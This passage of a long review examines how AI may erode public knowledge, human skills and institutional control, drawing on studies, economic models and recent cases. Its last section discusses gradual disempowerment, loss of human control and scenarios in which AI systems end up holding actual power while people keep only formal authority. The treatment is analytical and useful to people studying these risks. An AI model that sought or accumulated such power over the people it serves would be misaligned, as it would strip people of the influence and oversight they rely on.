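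A model can also take in its own output without new training, because many chatbots search the web before they answer and may find pages that contain earlier AI answers. In simulations, *RAG Collapse* (2026) found that answers collapsed when models retrieved documents they had written themselves. It warns that detecting AI text would not fully solve this. A journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films ever made and then writes the article by hand produces human-written text that reflects the model's answer. Journalists who all relied on Google's top results could cause the same narrowing, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

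### Cheap answers and the effort behind public knowledge

People, unlike models, choose what they learn from. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models people choosing between traditional sources and cheaper AI, whose answers lean towards the centre of what is known. Peterson measured the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 if AI had no price advantage, 0.22 if it was 20 percent cheaper and 0.40 if it was half the price. The damage grows with the discount, but these figures show no sign of a threshold. People who notice that unusual knowledge has become valuable can also seek it out, which is a balancing feedback.

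Acemoglu and colleagues derive a threshold. In their model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Someone who works on a case learns about both. For example, an engineer who traces a rare bug gets a working system and could also publish an explanation, which would mostly benefit strangers. If AI fixes the bug, the engineer has less reason to investigate, and the explanation never appears. General knowledge also goes out of date as diseases and software change, so people have to keep renewing it. As general knowledge declines, effort on particular cases becomes less useful, so people make even less effort.

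Whether this loop can sustain itself depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1 percent. A trap exists only if the elasticity is above 4, meaning that a 10 percent cut in the reward reduces effort by more than a third. This threshold comes from comparing actual effort with the effort needed to maintain knowledge when very little knowledge remains. If the remaining knowledge halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter. Actual effort falls only to a half at an elasticity of 2, so knowledge recovers, but it falls to an eighth at an elasticity of 6, so knowledge keeps declining.

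Below 4, more accurate AI reduces general knowledge gradually, and the knowledge returns if the AI is withdrawn. Above 4, as long as the AI's accuracy is below a critical value, a society that starts with plenty of knowledge keeps it, and one that starts with too little loses it. At the critical value, the high-knowledge state disappears in a fold bifurcation, and knowledge then declines to zero from any starting point.

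That collapse would still be reversible for a while. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a temporary ban on AI advice, followed by a permanent cap on the advice's accuracy, could rebuild the stock of knowledge. The ban fails only if knowledge has fallen too low for people to rebuild it without AI. Better sharing of what people learn raises the critical accuracy, but slowly. At large scales, each tenfold increase in the number of people who pool their knowledge raises it by the same fixed amount.

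An elasticity of 4 is a demanding condition. Economists usually estimate the elasticity of working hours with respect to pay at below 1, though unpaid effort might respond more strongly. If public knowledge depended less closely on individual effort, so that halving people's effort cut their public contribution by only 29 percent, the elasticity would have to exceed 8. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that the paper never estimates the elasticity, and that people may put the effort they save into other work that adds to public knowledge. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations, so nobody in it can learn from an older person who still knows how things work.

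The model also assumes that advice about a particular case is worthless without general knowledge. That assumption is why the collapse in the model is so complete, but it is often false, since a patient can benefit from the right pill without knowing any pharmacology.

In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues study an AI system that pools people's beliefs, and find a threshold in how fast it updates. Above that threshold, no way of weighting the training data will reliably improve what people learn. Separate systems trained on local or specialised data do reliably improve learning, and replacing them with one global system makes it worse in at least one respect. The threshold limits how well such a system can be designed, but a society that crossed it could slow the updates down again.

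### What has happened to public sources

The best evidence of decline comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared it with similar sites in Russian and Chinese and with two mathematics sites, where ChatGPT was less useful or harder to access. Posts on Stack Overflow fell 15.6 percent relative to those sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. According to *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026), the study's published version raised the figure to 25 percent, and another study found an average fall of 14 percent.

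The questions have changed too. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, studied more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025 and had an AI system grade a sample of those about the language Python. Basic questions fell from 33.5 percent of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7 percent three years after it, while advanced questions rose from 15 percent to 53.8 percent. The fall in basic questions was concentrated in popular topics, where AI models had the most training data.

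This makes the loss look smaller than the fall in posts suggests, since the site's archive already answered many easy questions about popular tools. But these figures are shares, so the number of advanced questions would also have fallen if total questions had dropped by more than about 72 percent. The decline is concentrated among newer users, according to research cited in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026). If beginners used to become the experts who answered questions later, the supply of answers could shrink years after the supply of easy questions did, though nobody has shown that this is happening.

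Other sites have not followed the same course. Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice with 90 hobby communities and found that advice posts rose by 5.1 percent relative to hobby posts in the six months after ChatGPT's release. They could rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4 percent. The share of posts written by AI rose only 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones, too little to hide a decline as large as the 8.3 percent that an earlier study reported.

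They also ran the same comparison at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and often found "effects" as large as the published ones, because communities were already growing at different rates. For example, posts in communities devoted to idle curiosity fell 18 percent after the launch, but they had been falling at about that rate for years. Before-and-after comparisons can therefore mistake existing trends for effects of ChatGPT. This does not explain away the decline on Stack Overflow, because they measured these trends on Reddit.

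The evidence about Wikipedia is less clear. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found people read and wrote articles less on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Ibrahim and Zaki describe the effects on contributions in the same study as "bounded".

### The closure of decomp.dev

The volunteer community at decomp.dev came close to ending on 15 October 2026, when its pseudonymous administrator, Encounter, announced that the site was closing because AI had "broken" the community side of the work (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). Members reconstructed the source code of video games from the finished programs, so that people could preserve old games, modify them or run them on new machines. A moderately sized game used to take a team years.

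Encounter accepted that AI, with human guidance and review, speeds up the work considerably, but AI also undermined the volunteers' rewards. Outsiders copied half-finished projects, had AI complete them and released barely working versions first, without contributing back. The site's progress counters had motivated people when every fraction of a percent took effort, but now anyone could raise them by paying for more AI.

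The closure was less complete than the announcement suggests. The site removed its public index and stopped accepting new projects, but it still tracks existing ones on their own pages, according to *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community* (Kicevski, 2026). *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (McClure, 2026) reports that some other groups have given up entirely.

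The case fits part of the loop in the economic models, because AI reduced the reward for effort that had benefited everyone. But output grew as the community shrank. AI can work from the original game, and anyone can check the result by compiling the new code and comparing it with the original program, so the supply of reliable material doesn't depend on the volunteers. Their departure means the loss of companionship, shared standards and perhaps the skill of doing the work by hand. The suddenness is also weak evidence of a tipping point, because one administrator chose the date.

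### Whether the knowledge can come back

Old answers survive in archives but go out of date. A good explanation of a programming library from 2021 may be wrong about the version people use now. AI companies therefore have a reason to pay for newer material, and Shumailov and colleagues predicted that genuine human data would become more valuable as AI text spread. In 2024, OpenAI made a deal to use Stack Overflow's content, and Google licensed Reddit's. Such deals are a balancing feedback if the money leads people to write more, but licensing old answers does not in itself give anyone a reason to write new ones.

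Much of the knowledge may have moved instead of disappearing. Programmers who once described a problem on Stack Overflow now describe it to a chatbot, and often tell it whether the solution worked. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the fall in public posts doesn't show whether knowledge has moved or been lost. If it has moved, AI companies may hold knowledge that the public can no longer search. A company could publish it, or a government could require publication with personal details removed, so this loss of access is reversible.

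AI can also add to knowledge directly. In 2026 AI systems solved long-standing problems in mathematics, and proof-checking software confirmed many of the solutions. This undermines the basic economic model's assumption that only human effort produces general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI produce some general knowledge too, the model no longer has a state of zero knowledge, although it may still have one with little knowledge. They expect AI's contribution to help most where checking is quick and easy.

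Checking an answer in medicine or local politics can take years or require someone to observe events in person. If doctors stopped recording unusual symptoms because an AI system had already recommended a treatment, later researchers could train new doctors and fund new journals, but they could not go back and examine the patients. Observations that can't be made later are the part of shared knowledge most at risk of irreversible loss.

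## Loss of human skill through reliance on AI

A doctor who lets AI decide what to look for may get worse at looking. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, cites a survey of American health-care workers in which 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The loss could reinforce itself if delegating to AI makes people less skilled and they then delegate more.

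Researchers distinguish deskilling from never-skilling. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, deskilling is the erosion of an ability someone already has, while never-skilling is the failure to develop an ability because AI does the work through which people would have learned it.

### Experienced doctors and pilots

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from 19 doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, using a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared the doctors' results before and after their clinics introduced AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, counting only the colonoscopies done without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. Every doctor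 had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist.

A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but nobody assigned the patients at random, so the patients doctors examined without the software after a clinic adopted it may have differed from earlier patients. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs confirmation.

A Norwegian trial did not confirm the Polish finding. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before, 26.7 percent with AI and 27.2 percent afterwards. A loss as large as the Polish one would have lowered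 their rate to about 22 percent, below the trial's margin of error, which extends down to about 23 percent. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9 percent of patients before, 39.5 percent with AI and 36.3 percent afterwards, but the final rate was no better than the first once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

Pedersen and colleagues think the timing explains the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped. Earlier research found that endoscopists move their eyes less when they use the software, so the Polish doctors may have fallen into a habit of waiting for a prompt. If that habit fades once doctors stop using the software, the harm is use-proportional. No one has yet tested this by taking the software away from the Polish doctors.

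Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with their aids switched off. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, although only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that shows where to steer switched off. They did worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer, which none of them practised. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon a landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and only one completed the exercise without a significant error.

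Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose these skills if they let the computer work alone, but not if they follow what it is doing. The researchers had no earlier test of the same pilots, however, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. Hand-flying skill may also decline. *Flying the Needles* (2016), which tested 126 airline pilots on a manual landing approach, concluded that automation erodes fine control.

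### People who are still learning

The evidence about learners is stronger because researchers can randomly assign them to use AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a mathematics experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Students with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 scored 48 percent higher on practice problems than students with no chatbot. When they later worked without it, they scored 17 percent lower than the students who had never had it. A third group used a version with instructions designed to protect learning. They scored 127 percent higher on the practice problems, and the later loss largely disappeared.

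The 17 percent figure compares students who had the chatbot with students who did not. It means that those with the chatbot learned less, not that they forgot mathematics they had known.

Programmers show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library and gave half of the developers an AI assistant. On a quiz immediately afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to Anthropic, which ran the study. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people need to check AI-written code. The AI group did not finish significantly faster.

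Within the AI group, scores varied with how people used the assistant. Four developers who let it write everything averaged 39 percent, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have scored higher anyway.

A much larger experiment, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), found the same division. The researchers gave 585 adults fraction problems, made GPT-5 available to about half of them, and then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, the AI group solved 71 percent and the others 77 percent. Of those with GPT-5, people who had mostly asked for answers solved 65 percent and people who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, although both had done about equally well on a test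 at the start.

The whole session took about 15 minutes, which is too short for anyone to forget fractions. The people without AI had just practised on 11 problems, and some of those with AI had got used to not trying. In an earlier version of the experiment, people who lost the AI also skipped more problems, though in the larger version the overall difference in skipping could have been due to chance. These are effects on effort and practice, which could build up into a loss of skill over years, but nobody has run an experiment long enough to find out.

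The effect is also not always negative. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, contrasts the students with inexperienced employees who seem to have kept what they learned from AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, links weaker learning to help that replaces a person's own reasoning.

Delegation can reduce skill, but this becomes a reinforcing loop only if low skill also increases delegation, and there is less evidence for that. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which weaker programming students were more likely to ask AI for help. This finding is consistent with a loop but is not enough to establish how strong it is.

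### A model with two stable states

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, argue that the loop is strong enough to produce a tipping point. Their model follows human capability H, which runs from 0 (no skill) to 1 (full skill), and delegation D, the share of tasks that people hand to AI:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

The first equation describes learning and forgetting. People learn at a rate α, but only on the tasks they still do themselves, so the learning term contains 1 − D. They also learn faster if they already know something, because new skills build on old ones. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill start learning. People forget at a rate β on the tasks they delegate.

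In the second equation, K is the AI's capability, measured on the same scale as H. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others around them delegate. The parameter γ sets the speed of the first effect, and δ sets the strength of the second. Delegation reinforces itself because it lowers skill, which widens the AI's lead and causes people to delegate more.

If K is below 1, the equations have two stable states, one in which people have full skill and delegate nothing and one in which they have no skill and delegate everything. A ridge separates them, as in the equation for a fold, and a society moves to the state on the side where it starts. When K reaches 1, the skilled state stops being stable, and full dependence is the only stable state left.

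Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people with some randomness in their behaviour. Average skill settled above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but at 0.59 when K was 0.85, 0.16 when K was 0.90 and 0.045 when K was 0.95. They place the threshold near 0.85 and describe dependence beyond it as practically irreversible.

### Problems with the threshold

The equations have no threshold at 0.85. Park and colleagues attribute the early collapse to random variation, which pushes some of the simulated people over the ridge before K reaches 1. This would be noise-induced tipping, and the value of K at which it occurs would depend on how much noise the programmer adds.

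The outcome also depends on where people start. The simulated people begin with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about a tenth of their tasks, so an AI at 0.85 is better than they are from the first step. From that position, the two equations also lead to collapse when solved with the paper's standard rates and no randomness. If people instead start with a skill of 0.95 and 2 percent of tasks delegated, the same AI does no lasting harm and they reach full skill. The 0.85 figure therefore depends as much on the simulated people's starting point as on the AI.

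The paper's evidence from real skills cannot test the threshold either. It covers students, endoscopists, pilots and users of satellite navigation, but Park and colleagues calculate each forgetting rate from a single measurement of decline, so the model would fit any decline perfectly. They acknowledge this and rely on the similarity between the cases, but the cases are less similar than they look. The students' 17 percent figure reflects a failure to learn, which the equation treats as forgetting.

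The figure for pilots, a 38 percent decline over 20 years, appears to come from the six of 16 pilots who flew a wrong heading. If the model had instead used the one pilot who mistuned a radio, the forgetting rate would be about a seventh as high.

A better test would follow skill over time. For this, the paper uses 102 mathematics results from the international PISA tests, covering 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, and its model accounts for 94.6 percent of the variation. But the model's measure of delegation is the share of people who use the internet. ChatGPT came out only at the end of the period, so the scores contain almost no information about the effects of chatbots. Park and colleagues also accept that many other things changed in schools over those two decades.

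They also count only three fitted numbers for their model, compared with 30 for a set of straight lines that fits slightly better. But three numbers shared by every country cannot explain why Finland scores so far above Indonesia. The model presumably starts from each country's own first score, in which case it uses 15 more numbers from the data.

The paper estimates K for real AI models by dividing their scores on four tests of knowledge, coding, medicine and law by those of human experts. GPT-3.5 averages 0.57, GPT-4 0.86 and GPT-4.1, from April 2025, 0.96. On this measure, K crossed the threshold in March 2023. Newer AI models have saturated such tests, so K is now at or very near its maximum of 1, where the paper's model predicts complete dependence from almost any starting point.

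Chess is a counterexample, because people still study the game even though computers have outplayed every human for about two decades. They do so partly because they enjoy it and partly because tournaments forbid them to consult a computer. The model leaves out such motives and assumes that people delegate whenever the machine is sufficiently better. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis, and say that evidence for it would be a sudden drop in skill as AI improves and a failure to recover when AI is removed.

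### How long recovery would take

The claim that the loss is irreversible depends on how slowly people relearn a skill they have completely lost. Park and colleagues give the relearning time as roughly 1/(αε), or 100/α, where α is the learning rate. At their standard rate of 0.05, this is 2,000 units of time.

Their own equation gives a much shorter time. If delegation is zero, the time to get from H = 0 to H = 0.5 is

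t = ln[(0.5 + ε)/(0.5ε)] / [α(1 + ε)]

With ε at 0.01, this comes to about 4.6/α, or 92 units. The figure of 2,000 comes from assuming that people keep learning at their slow initial rate, but in the model each gain in skill speeds up the next. Another part of the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 units, which the same calculation reproduces if people start from a skill of 0.01 instead of zero.

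At the paper's standard forgetting rate of 0.03, skill recovers faster than it is lost. Full delegation to AI takes about 130 time units to reduce skill from 0.5 to 0.01, and practice without AI takes about 78 to restore it.

Continued delegation is one of two things that could still make the loss last. Setting D to zero means nobody uses the AI. If it came back while people were still unskilled, they would start delegating again several times faster than they could learn. To match an AI at 0.9, they would have to practise without it for about 135 units. This hysteresis could make a short ban fail, but a society willing to keep the ban in place could recover.

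The other is very slow learning. The learning rate estimated from the school data is only 0.013 a year, at which recovery would take about 350 years. That would fit the paper's warning that a society which delegates for a decade might need centuries to recover. However, the forgetting rate from the same data is 0.004 a year, so a decade of complete delegation would erase only about 4 percent of the skill. Children also learn school mathematics from almost nothing in about ten years, so a rate estimated from slow drifts in national averages does not measure how fast a person can learn.

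### Practice without AI

The obvious remedy is to make people do some of the work themselves. Park and colleagues simulated this for an AI at 0.9:

| Share of tasks that people must do without AI | Average skill |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The paper recommends requiring 20 percent practice time, about one day a week, because it preserves 92 percent more skill than no requirement. But that still leaves people with less than a third of full skill, and only the 40 percent rule keeps more than half. These figures depend on the same doubtful simulation, so they are a poor guide to how much practice a hospital or an airline needs.

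Studies of pilots are more useful because they suggest which skills to practise. Casner and colleagues describe research from 1971 in which pilots stopped flying for four months. The pilots' hand control remained good, but their memory for procedures and their sense of the aircraft's position got much worse. Occasional practice may therefore be enough for hand control, while navigating and diagnosing faults need more frequent practice. The American aviation regulator has recommended more manual flying since 2013.

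Doctors who practise without AI on real patients can miss adenomas that it would have helped them find. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. If doctors worked without it on one patient in five, they would find adenomas in about 29 fewer patients out of every 1,000. The difference would be smaller for doctors like the experienced Norwegians, who gained nothing from the software.

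Simulators avoid this drawback, and Casner and colleagues think simulator training could maintain the thinking skills that flying requires. The training must include surprises, though. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings handled three unexpected failures no better than those who did not, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few faults.

Tests without AI can also give people a reason to practise. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers on a website where anyone can use AI, and checked which of them reached two supervised international contests that forbid it. The results suggest that the qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to practise better and exclude those who use it instead of practising. The two groups can look the same if judged only by their work on the website.

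### A profession without successors

The remedies so far help people who once had a skill, and Casner and colleagues warn that their findings assume pilots mastered flying first. A profession can lose its skills even if none of its members forgets anything, because they retire. Suppose 10,000 specialists have 30-year careers, and the same number retire every year. If the profession stops training newcomers, it will still have about 6,700 specialists after ten years, all of them experienced, and patients may not notice any change. After 30 years, it will have no specialists left.

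Current statistics would give little warning of a loss of skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI adoption mostly track how people use skills they already have, not whether the next generation is acquiring them. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

Even in medicine, there is little evidence about trainees. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved doctors' later colonoscopies, but the study included only six endoscopists. A 2026 review of five trials, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, identifies the effect of AI assistance on later work without it as the priority for future research.

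Retaining even a small number of experts would make a large difference to recovery. If 100 of the 10,000 specialists stayed on as teachers, and each skilled person trained two newcomers every five years, the profession would have 8,100 members again after 20 years, ignoring retirements. Park and colleagues recommend protecting the apprenticeships, training programmes and records that help beginners start. In their model, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 halves the recovery time.

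If no experts were left, people would have to relearn the skill from records, recordings and whatever AI could still teach them. Bastani and colleagues' tutor shows that a system that can replace practice can also support it. Relearning would be hardest for skills that people learn mainly by working side by side, such as the feel of a difficult operation. Relearning would also be dangerous if the AI had failed and patients needed the operation immediately.

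## Dependence of institutions on AI and loss of human influence

An organisation can become unable to stop using AI even if every decision to use more of it was sensible at the time. Some researchers think whole societies could become dependent on AI in the same way, until people have little influence over the institutions that govern them.

### How an organisation loses the ability to stop

Imagine an insurer whose 200 claims handlers settle 2,000 claims a day. It introduces AI, and four changes follow. The numbers are invented.

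| Step | What happens at the insurer | What going back would take |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | AI settles claims while the handlers check its work | A change of setting |
| Loss of staff and procedures | 180 handlers leave, and nobody updates the manual | A year or more of hiring and training |
| Growth in volume | Cheap handling lets the firm insure phone screens, and claims rise to 20,000 a day | 2,000 handlers, or far fewer claims |
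| Competition | Rivals also use AI, which settles a claim for $1 instead of $30 | A rule that binds every insurer |

Only the first step is easy to reverse. By the third, the original staff could settle only a tenth of the claims, so rehiring them would not be enough. The firm could still stop insuring phone screens and shrink to its old size, but it would then spend $29 more on each claim and lose customers to competitors. A regulator could prevent that by making all insurers change at once, as Sweden did with its drivers.

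Finance went through the third step long before modern AI. In 1968, Wall Street's clerks fell so far behind with their paperwork that the New York Stock Exchange closed every Wednesday for half the year. The exchange was trading about 13 million shares a day, while American exchanges now trade more than 10 billion, far more than clerks could process by hand. Few investors want to return to manual processing, so dependence on machines can be benign, but it becomes harmful when the machines do something people don't want and the losses from stopping them would be too great.

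Montoro (2026) reports in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the AI model Claude wrote over 90 percent of code contributions at Anthropic, the company that makes it, in September 2026. In the three months to the end of September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. At the 2024 pace, Anthropic would need more than 45 times as many engineers to produce the same amount. Its engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work, but someone who reviews 45 times as much code in the same number of hours can give each line only a forty-fifth of the attention. Montoro points out that Anthropic does not define a "contribution" or say how much of the code goes into use without human changes. If much of it is trivial, the company could stop using Claude with less disruption than one would infer from these figures.

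Research is also becoming more dependent on AI. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's model research and development in August, up from none in February, according to *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026). "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a brief instruction, under human supervision. About 30,000 agents, AI programs that work with some independence, were doing research and engineering.

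Each version of Claude helps to build the next, and Montoro reports that Anthropic considers this one of the greatest structural advantages in advanced AI development. A company that gave it up alone would fall behind. When Anthropic published its research figures, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for slower AI development, yet the company was rapidly delegating more work to AI. These positions are consistent if a company can slow down without falling behind only when its rivals slow down too.

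### The Pentagon's attempt to remove Claude

Anthropic has not tried to stop using AI, so its figures measure how much work it delegates, not how hard it would be to withdraw. The US Department of Defense provides better evidence, because in 2026 it ordered its staff to stop using Claude. Anthropic had refused to let the military use the model for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the department would not accept limits beyond those set by law. Until shortly before the order, Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified work, according to Fortune (2026). One official recalled that discovering this dependence was "like a whoa moment for the whole leadership".

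The department allowed six months to replace Claude, but a contractor's chief executive estimated in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) that certifying a replacement for classified networks could take 12 to 18 months. The software company Palantir had used Claude to build parts of a system for intelligence analysis and targeting, and would have to rebuild them. Some officials went back to searching large datasets with tools such as Excel. Others delayed the switch because they were still building automated tasks with Claude or expected the two sides to settle.

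Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining people who have learned to rely on the old model takes much longer.

The deadline also moved from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September, according to department memos reviewed by Breaking Defense (2026). This is weak evidence of dependence, because the last two dates come from counting the same 180 days from different start dates.

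The Pentagon was also considering OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, so the case mostly concerns reliance on one product rather than on AI in general. Some of the resistance came from people who thought Claude was better. The return to Excel, about eight months after Anthropic announced its $200 million contract, suggests that staff could still do some of the work without AI. An organisation that had delegated the same work for 20 years might have nobody left who knew how to do it.

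### Why institutions have served people

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a similar danger for whole societies, which they called gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people in order to function, and that AI could remove this need.

Companies need workers, so they have to pay wages, which workers then spend as customers. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Taxes on individual incomes and payrolls supply more than four-fifths of US federal revenue. Cultures need living, productive members, because a group whose beliefs made people unable to work or survive would tend to die out. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson calls this last argument a great point, although he rejects much of the rest.

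People could lose influence over institutions even if no AI system sought power. If AI did most of the work, companies could spend their money on computers instead of wages, a government could fund itself with taxes from AI companies, and harmful beliefs could spread without reducing anyone's output. Each loss of influence would make the others harder to correct. People without wages would have less money for political campaigns and newspapers, and their strikes would no longer stop production. A government that depended on AI companies for revenue would be reluctant to restrain them. If AI produced most of what people read and watched, it might persuade voters that delegating more to AI was desirable or inevitable.

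At first, the loss of human influence might look like ordinary inequality. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. A translator might therefore first lose work to another translator who uses AI better. Both would still see a person getting the work, even as fewer people had any influence over the industry.

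Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a state funded by AI with rentier states, which earn most of their income from natural resources and so depend less on their citizens' work. It argues that governments should start taxing AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Several Gulf monarchies give citizens generous benefits but little say in government, which suggests that people can lose influence without becoming poor. Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. But Norway still taxes its people heavily, so its experience doesn't show what would happen in a state that did not need their taxes.

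### A slope or a threshold

The share of work delegated to AI doesn't show whether the loss of human influence has a threshold. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They point out that someone can lose control at a low level and keep it at a higher one. For example, an engineer who no longer chooses each line of code may still decide what the program should do. Claude could therefore write 90 percent of a company's code without its staff losing 90 percent of their control. They lose the higher-level control, which matters more, when they can no longer change the goal or can't tell whether the program meets it.

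People could also lose influence without crossing any threshold. Suppose that half of a country's wealth belongs to people who supervise their AI closely and earn 5 percent a year, while the other half belongs to people who let their AI act freely and earn 10 percent. If both groups reinvest everything, the careful group's share gradually falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent after 50 years. In trying to make the strongest case for gradual disempowerment, Davidson describes a similar process in which cautious people become a shrinking minority.

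Bargaining is more likely to produce a threshold. Suppose that citizens demand a reform that would cost their government 10 percent of a year's national output, and threaten a three-month general strike. If people produce 60 percent of output, the strike would cost 15 percent of the year's total, so the government gives in. If they produce 30 percent, the strike would cost only 7.5 percent, so it refuses. The government starts refusing when the human share falls below 40 percent.

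Other demands would have different thresholds, because a less demanding reform is worth conceding for longer. Citizens' influence across many demands would therefore decline gradually. The exception is a demand that protects future bargaining power, such as the right to vote or to own a share of the AI companies. Losing one of these could lead to defeats on other demands, and this reinforcing feedback could turn a gradual decline into a tipping point. Nobody appears to have measured how strong the feedback is.

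A society could also pass a point of no return without tipping. An aircraft crossing an ocean reaches a point after which it no longer has enough fuel to go back, though its speed and course stay the same and the passengers notice nothing. Similarly, each year of delegation to AI might add the same amount to the difficulty of restoring human influence, until people could no longer restore it.

A state that no longer depended on its citizens' labour or taxes would still need people to enforce its orders, and soldiers and police officers sometimes refuse. The tipping point may therefore come only when machines can do the enforcing too. The two uses that Anthropic refused to allow are relevant here because autonomous weapons reduce a state's need for soldiers and mass surveillance makes it harder for opponents to organise.

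Sienicki and Sienicki consider disempowerment permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. Sahoo describes an end state in which people keep their votes and formal authority while AI systems hold the actual power. This state would be permanent only if voters could not use their remaining rights to take power back.

### Whether legal control would be enough

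Davidson thinks ownership would protect at least some people. Even if human labour became worthless, people would still own companies and land, and AI could invest for them. If AI systems earned wages of their own, competition from cheap copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the computers, and governments could tax whatever was left. Davidson therefore expects wealth to become concentrated among human owners rather than pass to machines.

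Defenders of Kulveit and colleagues' account answer that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but a person who lives entirely on investments has no such fallback. Legal title can also outlast real power. British governments still act in the name of the King, who decides almost nothing. However, Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him beheaded, so the monarchy is a poor precedent for a loss of power that nobody notices.

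Political leaders would also have strong reasons to keep control. Davidson asks why the few dozen people running the leading countries and AI companies would compete so fiercely that they all lost power, especially if truthful AI warned them. They deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. One reply is that a leader might accept a bargain that brought wealth and power for life but left AI in control afterwards. Leaders who refused could fall behind those who accepted, and an agreement to stop would require rivals to agree on how to share the gains.

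Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, despite AI reliably doing what people intend, is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not do what people intend. The objection is stronger against the claim that everyone loses influence than against the claim that most people do. A world run by a few dozen owners and officials would leave billions of people without influence. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a single score for humanity's influence does not show how that influence is distributed.

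Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests, and argues that handing decisions to a more competent and better-motivated system could increase people's effective control. But these AIs would still have to persuade the government, and in the strike example it would lose only 7.5 percent of output by refusing, however well an AI negotiator argued the citizens' case. Such advocates would help most while people still had jobs and votes to bargain with.

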